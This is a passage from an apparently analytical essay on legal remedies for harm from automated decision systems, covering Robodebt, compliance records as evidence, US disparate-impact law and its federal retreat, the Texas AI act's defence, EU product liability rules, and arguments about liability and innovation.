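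| From harm to remedy | Over five years for many parents; many claims still open | About five years to the first refunds, up to 13 for the last payments | About three years for Louis | No remedy after nearly four years in court |
| Did the practice end? | Yes, by 2020 | Yes, in November 2019 | Partly, for five years | No court has ordered it to |

Robodebt, the simplest of the four systems, has the largest reliable count of people affected. A law limited to machine learning would not have covered it.

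### Compliance records in court

A company accused of negligence can use its audits, assessments and certificates as evidence that it took reasonable care. Courts usually give such evidence some weight, but they can still find a company negligent when it followed normal practice. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about barges lost in a storm, an American appeals court held the tugs' owners liable because their radios did not work, although most tug companies supplied no radios. Similarly, a judge could accept a management system certificate as proof that an employer did what its competitors do, and still find that they all test too little.

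Reasonable care is often irrelevant in a disparate impact case. Under US employment law, the applicant must first show that a particular practice selects her group at a substantially lower rate. The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. If it succeeds, she can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. A certificate does not establish any of these points. A study showing that high scorers later did the job well would help the employer justify the practice, and an audit comparing several versions of the software could help either side argue about whether a less discriminatory alternative existed.

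California rules that took effect on 1 October 2025 explicitly allow courts and officials to consider whether an employer tested a tool for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, the results, and how the employer responded. Suppose two employers both find that their software selects women at 60% of the rate of men. One replaces the software and the other only files the report. Both could hold the same certificate, but the second employer's test would count against it.

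Robodebt's records counted against the government in the same way. Seeking legal advice in 2014 was a sensible precaution, but once officials had disregarded the advice, it became evidence that they knew of the risk. Having no records can also be dangerous. In July 2025 Massachusetts's attorney general obtained $2.5 million from the student lender Earnest Operations, after alleging, among other things, that the company had failed to test its AI lending model for disparate impact.

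A company that fears its own test results may have its lawyers commission the tests, hoping that legal privilege will keep the results out of court, or it may not test at all. Some legislators have therefore offered a legal defence to companies that test their systems.

#### The Texas defence

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026 and was still in force that December. It bans a short list of practices, such as building an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A defendant escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or another recognised framework for managing AI risk. Discovering the violation through testing or a complaint also counts.

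This is narrower than immunity for anyone who adopts a framework, because the company must have found the problem itself. But the clause does not explicitly require the company to have fixed it. Colorado's original AI act included that condition in a similar defence, but never took effect.

The Texas defence also applies only to claims under the Texas act, which the attorney general alone can bring. It does not protect an employer against a federal discrimination lawsuit. Someone in Mary Louis's position could not sue under the act, however complete or incomplete the company's records were, so she probably loses little from the defence itself. She loses more from another clause, under which a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove an intent to discriminate.

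A defence of this kind could still do some good if it leads companies to test. Since 2018, Ohio has offered a similar defence to businesses that follow a recognised cybersecurity framework and then suffer a data breach. But judges may defer to the framework's paperwork, as Lauren Edelman found they did with employers' equal-opportunity offices. California's approach guards against this better because it takes into account what the tests found and how the employer responded.

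### Europe's rules on evidence

The European Union has made it easier to sue over defective software, but only for some kinds of harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but does not have to prove that the maker was careless.

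Article 9 lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, once she has made her claim plausible. Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect or a causal link once she shows that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

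Suppose an app tells a diabetic patient to inject too much insulin and she ends up in hospital. If the company refuses to produce the app's logs, the court presumes that the app was defective and the company has to disprove it. A certificate for its management system would not be enough, because the directive excuses defects caused by obeying a legal requirement but has no similar exemption for following voluntary frameworks. The court would also presume a defect if the patient showed that the app breached mandatory safety rules, which probably include the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If so, legislators also delayed this second route to a presumption when they postponed those requirements.

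The directive would not help a rejected job applicant. It compensates for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. Its preamble states that financial loss alone, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered more of these cases. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused a system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October.

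Applicants can still use older laws. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to compensation for damage caused by unlawful data processing. Under EU discrimination law, if an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. Those facts are hard to find. In *Meister* (2012), the EU Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to know whether the employer had hired someone else, or why. The court added that an employer's refusal to give any information at all could be one of the facts suggesting discrimination. An employer that refuses to say whether software ranked its applicants might therefore weaken its defence.

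### The American retreat from disparate impact

In the United States, the federal government has largely stopped using disparate impact, the legal theory behind the SafeRent case. In Executive Order 14281, signed on 23 April 2025, President Trump told agencies to give the lowest priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints against employers, closed its remaining disparate-impact cases by the end of September 2025. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

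An executive order can't repeal a statute, so private claimants can still sue over disparate impact under employment law, where Congress codified it in 1991, and under housing law, where the Supreme Court recognised it in 2015. Agencies can still pursue deliberate discrimination. In 2023 the employment commission won $365,000 from the tutoring company iTutorGroup, whose software automatically rejected women aged 55 and over and men aged 60 and over. The commission could bring a similar case today.

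The effect is greatest where individuals cannot sue. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals may not sue under the disparate-impact rules for federally funded programmes, so a patient or benefit claimant depended on the government to enforce them. Where individuals can sue, they have lost the help of a government that could demand documents before any lawsuit began. The government had also filed a written statement supporting the tenants in the SafeRent case. Two federal appeals courts have held that only existing employees, not job applicants, can bring disparate-impact claims about age. Those rulings do not bind Judge Lin in California.

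Several states, by contrast, have strengthened protections against discrimination by AI. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025 that cover automated hiring tools. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, even if they did not intend it. A Connecticut law in force since October 2026 prevents employers from blaming AI as a defense against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). An applicant's protection therefore increasingly depends on where she lives, and in a state without such a law she may have to find and pay for her own expert.

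### Objections to relying on courts

Courts are slow. Everyone in the Dutch and Australian cases waited at least a few years for compensation, and some people died before receiving it. Defenders of litigation reply that it can end a practice much sooner than it compensates people. Robodebt had run for more than four years when a single test case forced the government to concede in November 2019, which prevented the new debts the scheme would have raised after that. But this benefit depends on someone bringing the right case early. Tribunals had been deciding individual Robodebt cases correctly for years, but they had no power to apply those decisions to anyone else.

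Lawsuits also reach few of the people affected. The SafeRent payments went to applicants in one state, and the number of people who registered for Robodebt's second settlement was less than a third of the number who had received unlawful demands. Paying people without waiting for them to claim would reach more of them. When the Australian government refunded Robodebt payments in 2020, it used its own records to find people, and most did not have to apply. An organisation could do the same if it had records of whom its software scored, which is another reason to require it to keep them.

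The best-supported objection to liability is that it discourages useful products. In the late 1980s, American patients began suing the makers of faulty jaw implants and, when those firms went bankrupt, the large chemical companies that had supplied the raw material. Several suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) that patenting of new implants then fell by about a third. A software company could similarly withdraw a hiring or benefits tool that works well, returning the decisions to people, who can also be biased, as Amsterdam found.

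*Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), by the same two economists, found the opposite effect in American states that limited payouts for medical malpractice. Those states later produced fewer new medical devices, apparently because doctors had less reason to buy technology that made treatment safer. Neither study concerns AI, but together they suggest that the effect of liability on innovation depends on whom the law holds responsible. The chemical suppliers had little control over how an implant was designed. Workday builds the features that rank applicants, while its customers decide whether to use them and how to configure them. Judge Lin's ruling on agency fits that division fairly well, because it makes Workday responsible for the part of the decision that employers delegated to its software and leaves the employers responsible for the rest.
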